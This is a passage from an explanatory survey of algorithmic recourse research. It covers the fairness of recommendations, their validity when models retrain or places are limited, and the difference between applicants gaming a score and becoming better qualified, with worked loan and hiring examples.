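Recourse can make two groups less alike even if it costs them the same. Gao and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Impact of Algorithmic Recourse on Social Segregation*, imagine a lender that tells men to improve their credit scores and women to get more education, because these are the easiest changes for each. If everyone follows the advice, men's and women's qualifications become less similar. A recession that made credit scores harder to raise would then mainly exclude men.

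In an artificial example, Gao and Lakkaraju measured segregation by comparing the distance between the groups' profiles with the distance between profiles within a group. They assumed everyone followed the advice.

| Type of recourse | Segregation index |
|---|---|
| Before anyone acts | 2.90 |
| Shortest route to acceptance | 3.23 |
| Nearest realistic profile | 3.42 |
| Balanced recourse | 2.35 |

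Their proposed remedy, balanced recourse, directs applicants towards profiles that are common among accepted people in both groups. On real data, it reduced the measures of segregation they report, while each existing method increased at least one of them on at least one dataset. But some of these increases were tiny, such as one index's rise from 0.1218 to at most 0.1252 on a large credit dataset.

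The remedy can also demand more of applicants. On the German credit data, the two versions of balanced recourse had average costs of 1.24 and 1.49, compared with 0.51 for Wachter and colleagues' method. Methods that look for realistic profiles also had higher costs, at 1.10 and 1.80. Someone who needs a loan would have to do more than the bank requires to make society less divided, and it is not obvious why that burden should fall on refused applicants. Gao and Lakkaraju accept that segregation is not always unfair, since groups may choose to specialise in different qualifications.

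### What equality would require

Gupta and colleagues train models to equalize the average cost that refused people face across groups. Critics of such measures object that they lower the standard for disadvantaged people. Gupta and colleagues reply that this assumes the original standard was right. That is a good answer when a bank refuses people who would have repaid, but not in the credit card example, where every decision was correct.

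In *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) found that in one simulation of Gupta and colleagues' method, the decision boundary gradually turned around until applicants had to make their records worse to be accepted. Equalising distances to the boundary therefore does not by itself ensure that a better record improves an applicant's chances.

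Bell and colleagues think fairness should account for where people start. In their example, two students, Anne and Dawn, apply to a programme for gifted children. Anne just misses the required score, while Dawn falls far below it, probably because of her family's circumstances. Both work hard and improve a great deal. Anne gets in on her next attempt, but Dawn has still not been admitted after reapplying three times. Following the economist John Roemer, Bell and colleagues argue that people should be compared with others from similar circumstances, so that they are rewarded for effort rather than luck. They would give each group places in proportion to its size and choose the highest scorers within it.

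The simulation ran 20 rounds of applications with 100 places in each. When the disadvantaged group started furthest behind and both groups worked equally hard, disadvantaged applicants who eventually got in had put in 64% more effort and waited 1.6 rounds longer than those in the other group. Proportional selection reduced the extra effort to 21% and almost eliminated the extra wait. When disadvantaged applicants worked twice as hard as the others, they waited about as long as the others even without proportional selection, and using it slightly increased their extra effort, from 61% to 67%.

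The simulation measures effort by how much a score improves, which undermines the moral argument. A student who gains three points by studying every evening in a noisy flat counts as making less effort than one who gains ten points with a private tutor. Researchers also can't yet check the results against real cases. Bell and colleagues know of no public dataset on people receiving and using recourse, and they doubt that lenders offer it.

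Proportional selection makes more sense for a school than for a bank. A school can teach Dawn what she has missed, and her progress may be a good sign of what she could do there. A bank may harm someone who has worked hard if it lends them money they still can't afford to repay. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also generally forbids American lenders to treat applicants differently by race or sex.

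MISOB and the method of Boxer and Neill both change the decision rule for everyone, without setting a separate threshold for each group. For qualified people whom the current model rejects, this is better than making recourse easier, because they should be accepted without having to change. It does less for people who are unqualified because they have had fewer opportunities.

For such cases, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest looking beyond the model to public policies such as subsidies and tax breaks. In the savings example, a rent subsidy that let the second applicant save 30% of a raise would cut the raise they needed from about $16,700 to $10,000, with no change to the lender's model. The lender could not arrange this alone, so taxpayers would bear the cost instead of the applicant.

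## Recommendations that no longer work when the applicant returns

An applicant told that repaying $6,667 would get them the loan will probably take this as a promise. But a standard recommendation only describes the current model's decision, and the applicant may need a year to find the money. Researchers call a recommendation valid if the institution accepts an applicant who follows it and reapplies.

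An applicant can make every recommended change and still be refused because the bank has changed its model, something else in the applicant's life has changed, or too many people want the same places. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) also discusses advice that fails when someone carries it out slightly wrong, but applicants have at least some control over that.

### When the institution retrains its model

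Institutions regularly retrain their models on new data. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju were the first to study how this affects recourse. They retrained models on later data, data from other places and corrected data, and found that each kind of update could invalidate recommendations from the best methods of the time. They also proved a trade-off between the effort a recommendation requires and its chance of failing.

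In the worked loan example, the bank scores applicants as 2 × income − 3 × debt and lends to those who score 4 or more. An applicant who repays the recommended $6,667 only just qualifies, with a score of exactly 4. If the bank retrains its model and the weight on debt rises from 3 to 3.2, the applicant's score drops to 3.73 and the bank refuses them again.

Robust recourse aims past the decision boundary to leave room for such updates. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju introduced the first method for this, ROAR, in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). It looks for the lowest-cost change that would still work under the worst plausible new model. Most later methods accept a small chance of failure:

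> minimise c(x, z) over all z such that at least a share p of the plausible future models accept z

The extra effort this takes depends on which future models the bank considers plausible. Suppose the bank thinks the 2 could fall to 1.9 and the 3 could rise to 3.2.

| What the bank allows for | Debt to repay | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $6,667 | 4 |
| Either number changing, but not both | $8,000 | 4.8 |
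| Both changing at once | $8,750 | 5.25 |

Allowing for both changes raises the applicant's effort by 31%. If the model then stays the same, they have repaid $2,083 more than they needed to.

Some earlier work guarded against every number in the model moving to its limit at once. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) restricted the combined change instead, which lowered the price of recourse, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Applicants benefit only if the bank's later updates stay within that restriction.

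Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) object in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that robust recourse makes applicants bear the whole burden of keeping recommendations valid, because the institution can switch to any plausible model and each applicant has to prepare for all of them. They tested three robust methods on 39 datasets, in 7,020 runs. In each run, they trained a model on half the data, assumed that refused people followed the recommendations, and checked how many would then be accepted by models trained on the other half.

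The more robust the advice, the more it pushed people towards profiles where accepted applicants heavily outnumber refused ones. These tend to be the profiles of the majority, so people had fewer options and disparities between groups grew. A self-employed applicant who could have qualified through large savings might be told to find a salaried job, because the data include few accepted people who are self-employed and have large savings.

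Ganesh and colleagues propose that the institution share the burden. Several models often predict about equally well but disagree about individuals, so a bank can choose the one that keeps the most recommendations valid. Suppose 200 people are working on their recommendations, and one new model would accept 130 of them while an equally accurate one would accept 185. By choosing the second model, the bank would spare 55 people another refusal at almost no cost to itself.

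This seems clearly better than asking all 200 to do more. But it has only been shown to work for routine retraining, because both halves of the data came from the same population. After a recession, every accurate model may be stricter. The same can happen if the original advice raised people's scores without making them more likely to repay, and the new model is trained on their defaults.

### When the applicant's circumstances change

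Advice can stop working even if the bank never updates its model, because the applicant's circumstances can change. Suppose the applicant spends a year paying off the $6,667, but their employer cuts their hours and their income falls by $2,000. Their score is then 3.6, below the 4 they need.

In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose features change over time while the model stays fixed. They tested robust versions of several methods, with and without causal models, on synthetic and more realistic data. These versions add a safety margin for uncertainty about the applicant's record, but the margin did not make up for trends in the data. The stronger the trend, the fewer recommendations still worked after 50 time steps.

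The value of an action can also depend on when someone takes it. A master's degree takes years and raises a person's salary only after a further delay. Someone who studies later in life may face a heavier financial burden and get a smaller raise.

De Toni and colleagues propose forecasting how applicants' features will change and recommending an action that should work on the date they plan to return. In their simulations, these recommendations held up better over time, but the institution needs a good forecast, and the method works with groups of similar people. They prove that no method can reliably find the best plan for a particular person unless the future is fully predictable.

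The wording of a recommendation also affects whether it keeps working. "Repay $6,667" can fail if the applicant's income drops. "Have an income of $40,000 and a debt of $13,333" works until the model changes, because it specifies every feature the model uses. De Toni and colleagues consider such complete recommendations unrealistic, since people can't control every feature. Complete recommendations would also leave the applicant with all the risk. Someone who lost $2,000 of income because their hours were cut would have to replace it as well as repay the debt.

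Some changes don't follow any trend, such as how well a student sleeps before resitting an exam. For that example, Plečko and colleagues give a formula for the test score:

> score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

Office hours count as 1 if the student attended and 0 if not, and the pass mark is 1. Ability, stress and sleep are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If stress and sleep are drawn again at random for the resit, a student who skipped office hours and scored 0 has only a 50% chance of passing after attending them. Attending adds the missing point, which would be enough if stress and sleep stayed the same.

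By the same formula, the student would need help worth about 3.3 points, instead of 1, to have a 90% chance of passing. Plečko and colleagues also consider students who are more stressed and sleep less before a resit. If average stress rises by 1 and average sleep falls by 1, attending office hours gives this student only about a 14% chance of passing.

### When places are limited

Suppose a university has 100 places, and the last person admitted scores 0.50. It tells 40 refused applicants to reach 0.51, and all of them do. They reapply the next year alongside a new cohort just like the first, in which 100 people score at least 0.50. Now 140 people meet the old cutoff, so the university has to refuse 40 of them.

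Those who followed the advice are among the most exposed because they have only just cleared the cutoff. If 95 of the new applicants score above 0.51, only five places remain for the 40 people who followed the advice. A higher target would have protected more of them, as these invented figures show:

| Target for the 40 | New applicants above the target | Places left for the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 95 | 5 |
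| 0.55 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.65 | 60 | 40 |

The university admits 100 people in every row, so any of the 40 who get in take places that would otherwise have gone to new applicants. The table also assumes that all 40 can reach the target, which becomes less likely as the target rises.

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated this kind of competition over 50 rounds. They started with 100 applicants, and in each round they awarded ten places and added eight to twelve new applicants. They measured *recourse reliability*, the share of people reaching the previous cutoff who then got in.

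Reliability was close to zero when applicants hit their targets exactly, about half or more of them acted on the advice, and at least nine new people arrived each round. It varied more when people could overshoot or fall short. If fewer new people arrived than there were places, the cutoff fell, so the advice worked but people had done more than they needed to. The cutoff rarely stayed the same, because that requires exactly as many people above the old cutoff as there are places. The applicants' features were random numbers, so these results show possible effects of competition but not how common they are.

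#### Setting a better target

In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) trained a program by trial and error to predict which score would be high enough for acceptance. Their simulated applicants could give up, fail to make a change or wait before reapplying. In most tests, nine people were accepted and ten new applicants arrived each round.

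They compared the program with the usual advice to reach the last cutoff, including in a simulation that took applicants' starting features from German credit records:

| | Last cutoff | Predicted target |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants who reached the target and reapplied | 78% | 40% |
| Share of those who got in | 43% | 89% |

Multiplying the two rows gives a rough estimate of what happens to 100 refused applicants. With the last cutoff as the target, about 34 are accepted and 44 reach the target but are refused again. With the predicted target, about 36 are accepted and only 4 reach it but are refused again. The better predictions therefore greatly reduce second refusals among people who reach the target, but barely change how many are accepted. More people never reach the target, and some of them will have wasted effort trying.

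In one run, the program predicted less competition and set a target of 0.60, below the previous cutoff of 0.63, and everyone who reached the target and reapplied got in. A rule that always adds a safety margin would have required unnecessary work.

Recommendations that stay valid for longer are harder to follow. Ceccon and colleagues set reliability at about 95% and found that 71% of refused applicants reached the target and reapplied when the recommendations had to last one round, compared with 45% when they had to last five. When changes were harder to make, the figures were 30% and 25%.

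In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) also considers whom to advise. In this model, nobody new arrives, and after people act, the institution recalculates the cutoff to accept the same share of the population, usually 40%. The tests use four real datasets and two synthetic ones, but people's responses are simulated, and most tests assume that everyone follows the advice they get.

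Advising everyone within reach to aim for the old cutoff took effort and got few more of them accepted than doing nothing. Asking for larger changes worked better. On Californian census data, when each person had a personal target, raising the maximum effort per person from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share of refused people who later got in from 9.6% to 51.4%, and average effort from 0.05 to 1.11. One common target got about as many people in with an average effort of only 0.61.

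The institution can also save people effort by not advising those who are unlikely to benefit. In one test on synthetic data, choosing whom to advise cut average effort from 0.223 to 0.148, while the share of refused people who got in fell only from 14.4% to 13.9%. But on American census records, the same approach gave recommendations to 84% of the men and 67% of the women who could have reached the old cutoff. The share of refused men who got in rose by 23 percentage points, compared with 11 for women.

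These figures measure success only among the people who were refused at first, although Jabbari acknowledges that accepted people can lose out. If 1,000 people apply for 400 places, accepting 51.4% of the 600 who were refused means that about 308 of the original 400 lose their places. A policy can therefore score very well on this measure when it has mostly changed who gets in, at considerable effort.

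#### When everyone keeps improving

Repeating the process may not help people catch up. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) presents a theoretical model that offers recourse to everyone but selects only a fixed share of people each round. The people selected set the standard for the next round, and the effort needed to reach it rises with the square of the distance, so someone twice as far away needs four times the effort.

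In one example, university candidates can raise their score on the GRE, an admissions test, but can't change their grades. Refused candidates improve quickly for about 20 rounds, then more slowly as they approach the maximum score of 340. Further gains on the test then help less. In the extreme case, only features that people can't change decide who gets in, and the gap between the groups becomes permanent.

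The mechanism is plausible for elite admissions, but it partly follows from how Yang and Zhu set up the scoring. Their institution has no record of who turned out to be qualified, so it weights each feature by the average profile of the people it currently selects. A bank that learns from repayments would not have to do this.

#### When there are several institutions

Sometimes there are enough places overall, but too few at the institutions that applicants could most easily get into. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* matches 200 refused applicants to 15 simulated lenders with 200 places between them. It measures welfare, which is higher when applicants need less effort to be accepted. With the original division of places, welfare was 84% of what it would have been if everyone could go to the lender that was easiest for them. The figure was 83% on a criminal justice dataset.

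Moving places between lenders, without adding any, raised both figures to 100%. A version that penalised large moves still reached 95% and 93%. But this approach requires a central planner who can assign applicants and move places, which a school district might have but competing banks don't.

### Should the institution guarantee the outcome?

Ceccon and colleagues compare a failed recommendation to a broken promise. They argue, following Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, that recourse should either be permanent or have an explicit expiry date. How much an institution should guarantee depends on why the recommendation might fail.

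The case for a guarantee is strongest when a bank retrains its model, because the bank decides when to retrain and which model to use, and the applicant can't predict the change. The bank could promise to apply the old model to anyone who makes the recommended changes by a certain date, provided the rest of their record is no worse.

Suppose 100 people do so, and the new model would refuse 20 of them. If the bank lends to those 20 anyway, 15 repay, earning it $1,000 each, and five default, costing it $5,000 each. The bank loses $10,000 overall, or $100 for each of the 100 promises. The robust recommendation in the loan example would have required every applicant to find another $2,083. With these invented figures, it makes far more sense for the bank to bear the risk.

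The guarantee would cost much more after a recession, when there may be good reasons for the new model to reject people. It could also harm applicants by giving them loans they can't repay. An expiry date limits both problems, but it should leave people enough time to make the changes. The condition about the rest of the record also helps, since a bank should not have to lend to someone who has just lost their job. Applicants therefore still bear the risk of bad luck.

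When places are limited, the guarantee may cause other applicants to lose out. If the university reserves 40 of its 100 places for people who followed its advice, it has to turn away 40 new applicants who would otherwise have got in. It could add 40 places instead, but few universities can expand by 40%. Fonseca and colleagues suggest adjusting the number of places where possible to keep the cutoff stable.

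They also suggest telling applicants their chances, in the form "If you make these changes by this date, there is a Y% chance that you will be accepted." This is more honest than presenting a target as certain, and it lets people decide whether the effort is worth the risk. But to estimate the percentage well, an institution needs records of the same people before and after they followed its advice. Plečko and colleagues show that one can't tell from ordinary application records how closely a person's second attempt will resemble their first. An institution that has never given recourse won't have the records it needs, but it can start collecting them with the first people it advises. In the meantime, it can tell applicants that the target is based on last year's cutoff and that the next one may be higher.

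## Raising the score versus becoming better qualified

Recommendations can also stop working because applicants followed them. If the changes raise people's scores without making them more likely to repay, many will default, and the next model will be less likely to approve later applicants who make the same changes.

### Causes and signs

Some features cause a person to be qualified, while others are only signs of it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, give the example of a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for a software engineering job. In the company's past data, qualified people often have a relevant master's degree or a busy profile on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and record each change as a "commit".

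An applicant improves by changing a cause of qualification, and games the score by changing only a sign of it. A master's course teaches software engineering, so taking one makes an applicant better qualified. Commits are a sign of skill, because skilled people write more code and so have more commits. An applicant who installs a tool that makes commits automatically every day will raise the score without becoming more skilled.

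Gaming can harm other people too. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that admits visitors without a recent test only if a model predicts that they are unlikely to have Covid. Vaccination lowers a visitor's risk of infection. Cough drops may get the visitor admitted by hiding a symptom, but they don't make the patients any safer.

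An applicant can game a score in good faith, although the word "gaming" suggests cheating. If the company's letter recommends more commits, an applicant who makes them is following its advice. They might even write real software every evening, which would make them a better programmer. A model that only counts commits gives the same credit to someone who generates them with an automatic tool, so if the company later stops rewarding commits, both applicants lose the benefit.

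Ustun and colleagues warned in 2019 that telling people how to get accepted could harm them. If a bank correctly expects an applicant to default, a change that gets them the loan without helping them repay it leaves them with a debt they can't afford. One list of suggested changes that their software produced, for a 28-year-old, included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. Because the model was linear, it must have raised applicants' scores for late payments of that length, even though paying late doesn't make anyone a safer borrower.

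Under one proposal, a bank would list every action that leads to acceptance, estimate from past data which ones also make people more likely to repay, and recommend only those.

### Three kinds of recommendation

Improvement-focused causal recourse, which König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup introduced, looks from the start for actions that would make the applicant better qualified. The table compares it with the two older approaches for an applicant who has no degree and few commits, and who could get more commits much more easily than a degree. As before, x is the applicant's record today, z is the record afterwards, c is the cost and f is the model's decision. The expression do(a) means that the applicant carries out action a, and p is the required chance of success.

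| Method | What it solves | Advice to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | minimise c(x, z) such that f(z) = accept | Make more commits |
| Causal recourse | minimise c(x, a) such that P(f(z) = accept, given x and do(a)) ≥ p | Make more commits |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse | minimise c(x, a) such that P(qualified afterwards, given x and do(a)) ≥ p | Get a master's degree |

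Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse accounts for how changing one feature affects the others, but it still targets the model's decision, so it can still recommend commits. The improvement-focused method adds the applicant's real qualification to the causal model and targets that instead.

In their 2022 paper, König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated datasets, two of them modelled on real cases, which let them check who had really become qualified. In a dataset about programming skill, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, while the improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience. In the three datasets where gaming was possible and worthwhile, the two older methods made almost nobody better qualified.

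In the fourth dataset, every feature was a cause, so gaming was impossible. Causal recourse still improved only about half the people who followed it, because it aimed to get them just past a threshold of 50%, and half the people with an accurate score of 50% are qualified.

Becoming qualified doesn't help an applicant much if the model fails to notice. König and colleagues therefore prove a lower limit on the chance of acceptance, where γ is the chance that following the advice makes the applicant qualified and t is the model's threshold:

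> chance of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) ÷ (1 − t)

If the model is accurate, the scores of people who follow the advice average γ. Accepted people score at most 1 and refused people score at most the threshold t, so the average can reach γ only if the model accepts enough of them. With a threshold of 50%, advice that gives a 95% chance of becoming qualified gives at least a 90% chance of acceptance, while advice that gives a 75% chance of becoming qualified guarantees only a 50% chance of acceptance.

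The limit applies only if the model stays accurate for people who have changed their features. König and colleagues show that the best possible model stays accurate, on average over groups of similar people, when those people change only features that cause the outcome and no unrecorded factor influences both the features and the outcome.

### How advice can defeat itself

Suppose the company interviews anyone whose profile gives at least a 50% chance of being qualified, and then recommends commits to the people it refused. With invented numbers, this is what happens:

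1. The company's records contain 300 people with many commits and no master's degree. Of these, 240 are qualified, or 80%, so the model accepts this profile.
2. Another 300 people, whom the model refused, follow the advice using an automatic tool. Only 30 of them are qualified, the same as before.
3. The company interviews all 300, as its letter implied it would, and finds out who can program.
4. It refits the model. Of the 600 people with this profile, 270 are now qualified, which is 45%.
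5. The new model refuses everyone with this profile, including people who have spent months on the same advice and are only now reapplying.

If the company had recommended the degree, 210 of the 300 might have been qualified by the end of the course. The share of qualified people among degree holders would then have fallen only from 80% to 75%, and the model would have kept accepting them.

People who act quickly get their interviews, and those who take longer are refused because of how the early ones performed. Self-taught programmers, who never needed the advice, also lose out because the model no longer accepts the commits that used to get them an interview.

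König and colleagues call recourse *performatively valid* if this can't happen, meaning that anyone whose new record satisfies the original model would also satisfy the best model refitted on any mixture of old and new data. They prove that recourse is performatively valid if, once the institution knows an applicant's current record, knowing what they did on its advice would not help it predict whether they are qualified. In the example, knowing this would help a lot, because 80% of the people who had many commits all along are qualified, compared with 10% of those who added them on advice.

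Provided that no unrecorded factor influences several of the variables at once, they find only two ways for recourse to fail this test.

#### Advice that changes a sign

In a hypothetical closed psychiatric facility, patients can apply to spend a day outside. Staff add a patient's long-term safety score to the score from a short examination of their mood that day, and approve the request if the total is at least 0. A patient with a long-term score of −1 needs at least +1 on the examination, and learns to give the answers that earn it.

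Under König and colleagues' formulas, half of the patients who honestly get these two results are safe to go out. Coached answers don't indicate whether a patient is safe, so only about 16% of coached patients are, the same share as among all patients with a long-term score of −1. Each coached patient lowers the share of safe patients at this total, and the refitted model rejects patients who have it. By then, the facility may already have let out patients who went on to harm themselves.

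#### Advice that depends on a sign

Advice to change a cause of being qualified can also fail. In another invented example, people's autonomy is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the company can't observe it. People without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and people with a degree are qualified if it is above 0.45. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are.

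The company accepts everyone with a degree, because 55% of them are qualified. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and recommends that they get a degree. But their lack of activity means their autonomy is below 0.55, so a degree qualifies only the roughly 18% whose autonomy is between 0.45 and 0.55. Those who get the degree then have the same record as the other graduates. Once they make up a fifth of the people with that record, the share who are qualified falls to about 48%, and the new model rejects them all, including the original graduates.

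The degree did teach people something, but for about 82% of those who followed the advice it wasn't enough. The more detailed version of improvement-focused recourse, which uses everything in an applicant's record, would have estimated the chance of success at 18% and searched for a better option. The simpler version relies on group averages, so it would have recommended the degree to anyone satisfied with a 55% chance.

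König and colleagues identify two situations in which advice to change only causes stays valid. In the first, the unrecorded influences are new each time, like a patient's mood on the day. In the second, they combine in a simple way, for example by adding up, so the old record contains no information about them that the new one lacks.

#### The size of the effect

They tested this in five simulated settings and one built from real college records, where the model predicted first-year grades. After rejected applicants followed the advice they were given, the researchers refitted the model on data in which those applicants made up a third. Among people who followed the same advice, they then compared how many the old model accepted with how many the new one did. Some rows show a range for causal recourse because the researchers tried two versions of it.

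| How the features relate | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, influences add up | −94 points | −90 to −93 | 0 |
| Linear, influences multiply | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Curved, influences add up | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Curved, influences multiply | −1 | −1 to −16 | 0 |
| Cubed | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College records | −81 | −79 to −81 | 0 |

These falls are very large, but the researchers designed the tests to produce gaming. Every setting had one cause and one sign, and the researchers made the sign easier to change, so the older methods always recommended changing it. The results show what happens when many people follow advice to game, but give little evidence of how often real lenders give such advice. The fourth row also shows that gaming sometimes keeps working.

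An applicant who raises their score without becoming better qualified may be fine if few others do the same, since a few extra records barely affect the next model. A letter telling an applicant how to be accepted can therefore be good advice if one person receives it but bad advice if a thousand do. The institution knows how many letters it has sent, but the applicant does not.

### When the institution keeps retraining

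A company that stops rewarding commits may start rewarding something else, and refused applicants then get a new recommendation. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study whether this process ever settles down. In their model, the institution recommends whatever action raises an applicant's score most after subtracting its cost, which works out as

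> action = (κ ÷ 2) × C⁻¹ × G × w

Here w is the list of the model's feature weights, C is how hard each feature is to change, G describes how a change in one feature spreads to the others, and κ is how strongly people respond. If the model's weights all double, people change their features by twice as much. A separate list gives the effect of each action on the true outcome, such as repayment. That effect is zero for actions that only raise the score.

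The institution then refits its model to the changed applicants, they respond to the new weights, and the cycle repeats. The process has settled when refitting gives the same weights again, so that a recommendation keeps working from one round to the next. Avasarala and colleagues prove that it settles if people respond weakly enough, but their proof covers only values of κ below about a hundred-millionth. On simulated loan data, full refitting settled for small values of κ but not for 5, 10 or 15. On Taiwanese credit card records, it settled within a few rounds for every value they tried. In practice, an institution would have to test its own case.

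They conclude that recourse which ignores causal structure can provoke large, misdirected responses, and that accounting for that structure leads to equilibria with less gaming. The theory makes this plausible, but their experiments mainly support a narrower claim, that the advantage of models that anticipate people's responses over models that don't grows as people respond more strongly. The experiments test both kinds of model on applicants who follow the same causal graph, so they don't measure how much gaming the causal knowledge prevents. In the Taiwanese data, the "true outcome" was also another model's prediction from the applicants' features, not whether they repaid.

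### What people do when a rule rewards behaviour

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated applicants. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where some lenders set credit limits partly by how people use their phones. (The current version of the study is called *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026); the results below are from the 2020 version.)

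Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use. In some weeks, the researchers paid randomly chosen people to change one behaviour, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts, to measure how hard each behaviour was to change. They also offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if their phone use led the app to classify them as, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person. Some participants got more information than others about how the app classified people.

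People changed what was easy to change:

- They altered outgoing calls and texts more readily than incoming ones, which depend on somebody else.
- They altered texts more than calls, which cost more.
- They altered simple measures, such as the average length of a call, more than complicated ones, such as how much the length varied.

When participants knew the rule, the predictions of ordinary models became 23% worse on average. Björkegren and colleagues also built models that accounted for how participants would respond to the rule, and the predictions of those models became only about 8% worse.

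The experiment by Björkegren and colleagues is good evidence that real people will change the behaviours a rule rewards when they know which ones count. It is weaker evidence about recourse, because nobody had been refused anything and the stakes were small. The experiment also left out behaviours that cause the outcome, so participants had no way to improve. Sending more texts, for example, doesn't make anyone richer. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would have chosen to improve if they could, or whether they would still have done so when gaming the rule was easier.

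One defence against gaming is to give less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. In one simulation, this cut the weight on the easiest behaviour from 3.04 to 0.50. Ordinary retraining did much worse. When the institution used only its most recent data, the weight on that behaviour swung between high and low without settling. When it used all its past data, it had to announce more than a thousand rules to get close to a stable one. Each new rule would have changed the requirements for people trying to qualify.

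A lender can make its rule hard to game by rewarding only features that people can't easily change, but this leaves refused applicants with fewer practical ways to be accepted, whether or not they deserve the loan. Improvement-focused recourse needs features that people can change, and changing them must also make people better qualified.

A model can also predict accurately when applicants are not well off. Björkegren and colleagues point out that if everyone is equally good at gaming, everyone's behaviour shifts by the same amount and the model can predict as well as ever. The effort is wasted, but a firm that cares only about its own profits has no reason to prevent this. Their method lets an institution take people's wasted effort into account when it designs the rule, if it chooses to.

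### What improvement asks of applicants

König and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that improvement usually takes more effort than gaming. Whether it is worth it depends on the applicant. Here are three people whom the software company refuses, none of whom has a degree or many commits:

| Applicant | Told to make more commits | Told to get a master's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Already skilled, but keeps code private | Gets an interview and may well get the job | Spends years learning what they already know |
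| Unskilled, and able to study | Gets an interview and probably fails it | Probably becomes qualified |
| Unskilled, and unable to study | Gets an interview and probably fails it | Has no recourse |

A skilled applicant who games the score corrects the company's mistake with almost no effort or expense. Milli and colleagues use "social burden" for the effort and expense qualified people need to be accepted, and sending them to university greatly increases it. A programming test that lets them prove what they can do would be better than either recommendation.

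Unskilled applicants who can study gain most from improvement-focused advice, since a degree remains useful if the company changes its model or another employer is hiring. The method has no recommendation for applicants who can't study. Compared with being told to make commits, they lose only an interview they would probably have failed. If the company is honest with them about this, they can look for other work without first spending months on their GitHub profile.

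Gaming is more dangerous for loan applicants than for job applicants, because defaulting on a loan can damage someone's finances for years, while failing an interview wastes an afternoon. König and colleagues (2025) advise institutions to give only recommendations that can make the applicant better qualified. This is a good rule for banks, but it is less clearly right for employers, especially if their models often overlook skilled people.

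The harder objection is that institutions rarely know what causes what. The detailed version of improvement-focused recourse needs an equation for every feature and for the qualification itself. The simpler version needs only a correct map of which variables cause which, but must assume that no important common cause is missing. König and colleagues accept that this knowledge is seldom available, but reply that nobody can guide action without it. Karimi and colleagues defend causal recourse in a similar way.

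Even so, a mistake does more harm when the advice is demanding. Suppose the master's course teaches little, and graduates do well only because talented people tend to enrol. The degree, like commits, is then just a sign of skill. Applicants who follow the recommendation are still gaming the score, but they pay tuition and lose years of earnings to do it. The credit-builder trial in St. Louis shows how easy this mistake is to make, since the borrowers who seemed to benefit from the loan were already improving.

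Before recommending an expensive change to thousands of people, an institution could run a similar trial. It could help a randomly chosen group make the change and check whether they turn out better qualified than the rest. This would be excessive for advice to pay off a small debt, which costs little and is probably useful anyway, but it seems reasonable to expect it of an employer that tells people to go back to university.

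"Qualified" can be hard to define. A bank can check whether someone repaid, but an employer may have only its managers' opinions of the people it hired. If those managers undervalue people who learned to program on their own, becoming "qualified" partly means becoming more like the people the managers prefer.

König and colleagues think gaming the model may be justified when the model does something morally questionable. They describe a person refused entry to an event because the model links their country of origin with Covid. Improvement-focused recourse would tell this person to get vaccinated. That may be sensible medical advice, but it doesn't mention the country of origin, so König and colleagues would also tell them that the model would have predicted a lower risk if they came from somewhere else.

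## Whether recourse makes decisions less accurate

Fokkema and colleagues prove that standard recourse can increase the number of wrong decisions even if an institution tries to avoid gaming by recommending only changes that make applicants better qualified. This happens because recourse takes people to the model's decision boundary, where its predictions of who will repay are least certain.

They conclude that recourse in its current form is not reliably beneficial and needs rethinking. The proof is correct, given its assumptions. It is less clear whether the extra mistakes leave anyone worse off, because that depends on which mistakes they are and what consequences they have.

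### Risk with and without recourse

Fokkema and colleagues compare the same population in two situations. Without recourse, the model decides on each applicant's current record x. With recourse, refused applicants who act on a recommendation come back with a new record z, and the model decides on that. The risk is the share of decisions that turn out to be wrong:

> risk without recourse = P(f(x) is wrong)
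>
> risk with recourse = P(f(z) is wrong), where z = x for anyone who changes nothing

Refusing someone who would have repaid and lending to someone who defaults each count as one mistake. Fokkema and colleagues call recourse beneficial if it lowers the risk of a mistake and harmful if it raises that risk.

The risk with recourse depends on what the change does to an applicant's chance of repaying. They study two extremes:

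- **Compliant case:** the applicant becomes as likely to repay as people who had the new record all along.
- **Defiant case:** the record changes, but the applicant's chance of repaying stays the same.

Applicants follow the institution's recommendation in both the compliant and the defiant case, despite the names. Suppose someone with a 10% chance of repaying reaches a record at which half of all borrowers repay. Their chance rises to 50% in the compliant case and stays at 10% in the defiant case, which is pure gaming. Most real advice probably falls between these cases, and the risk then lies between their two results.

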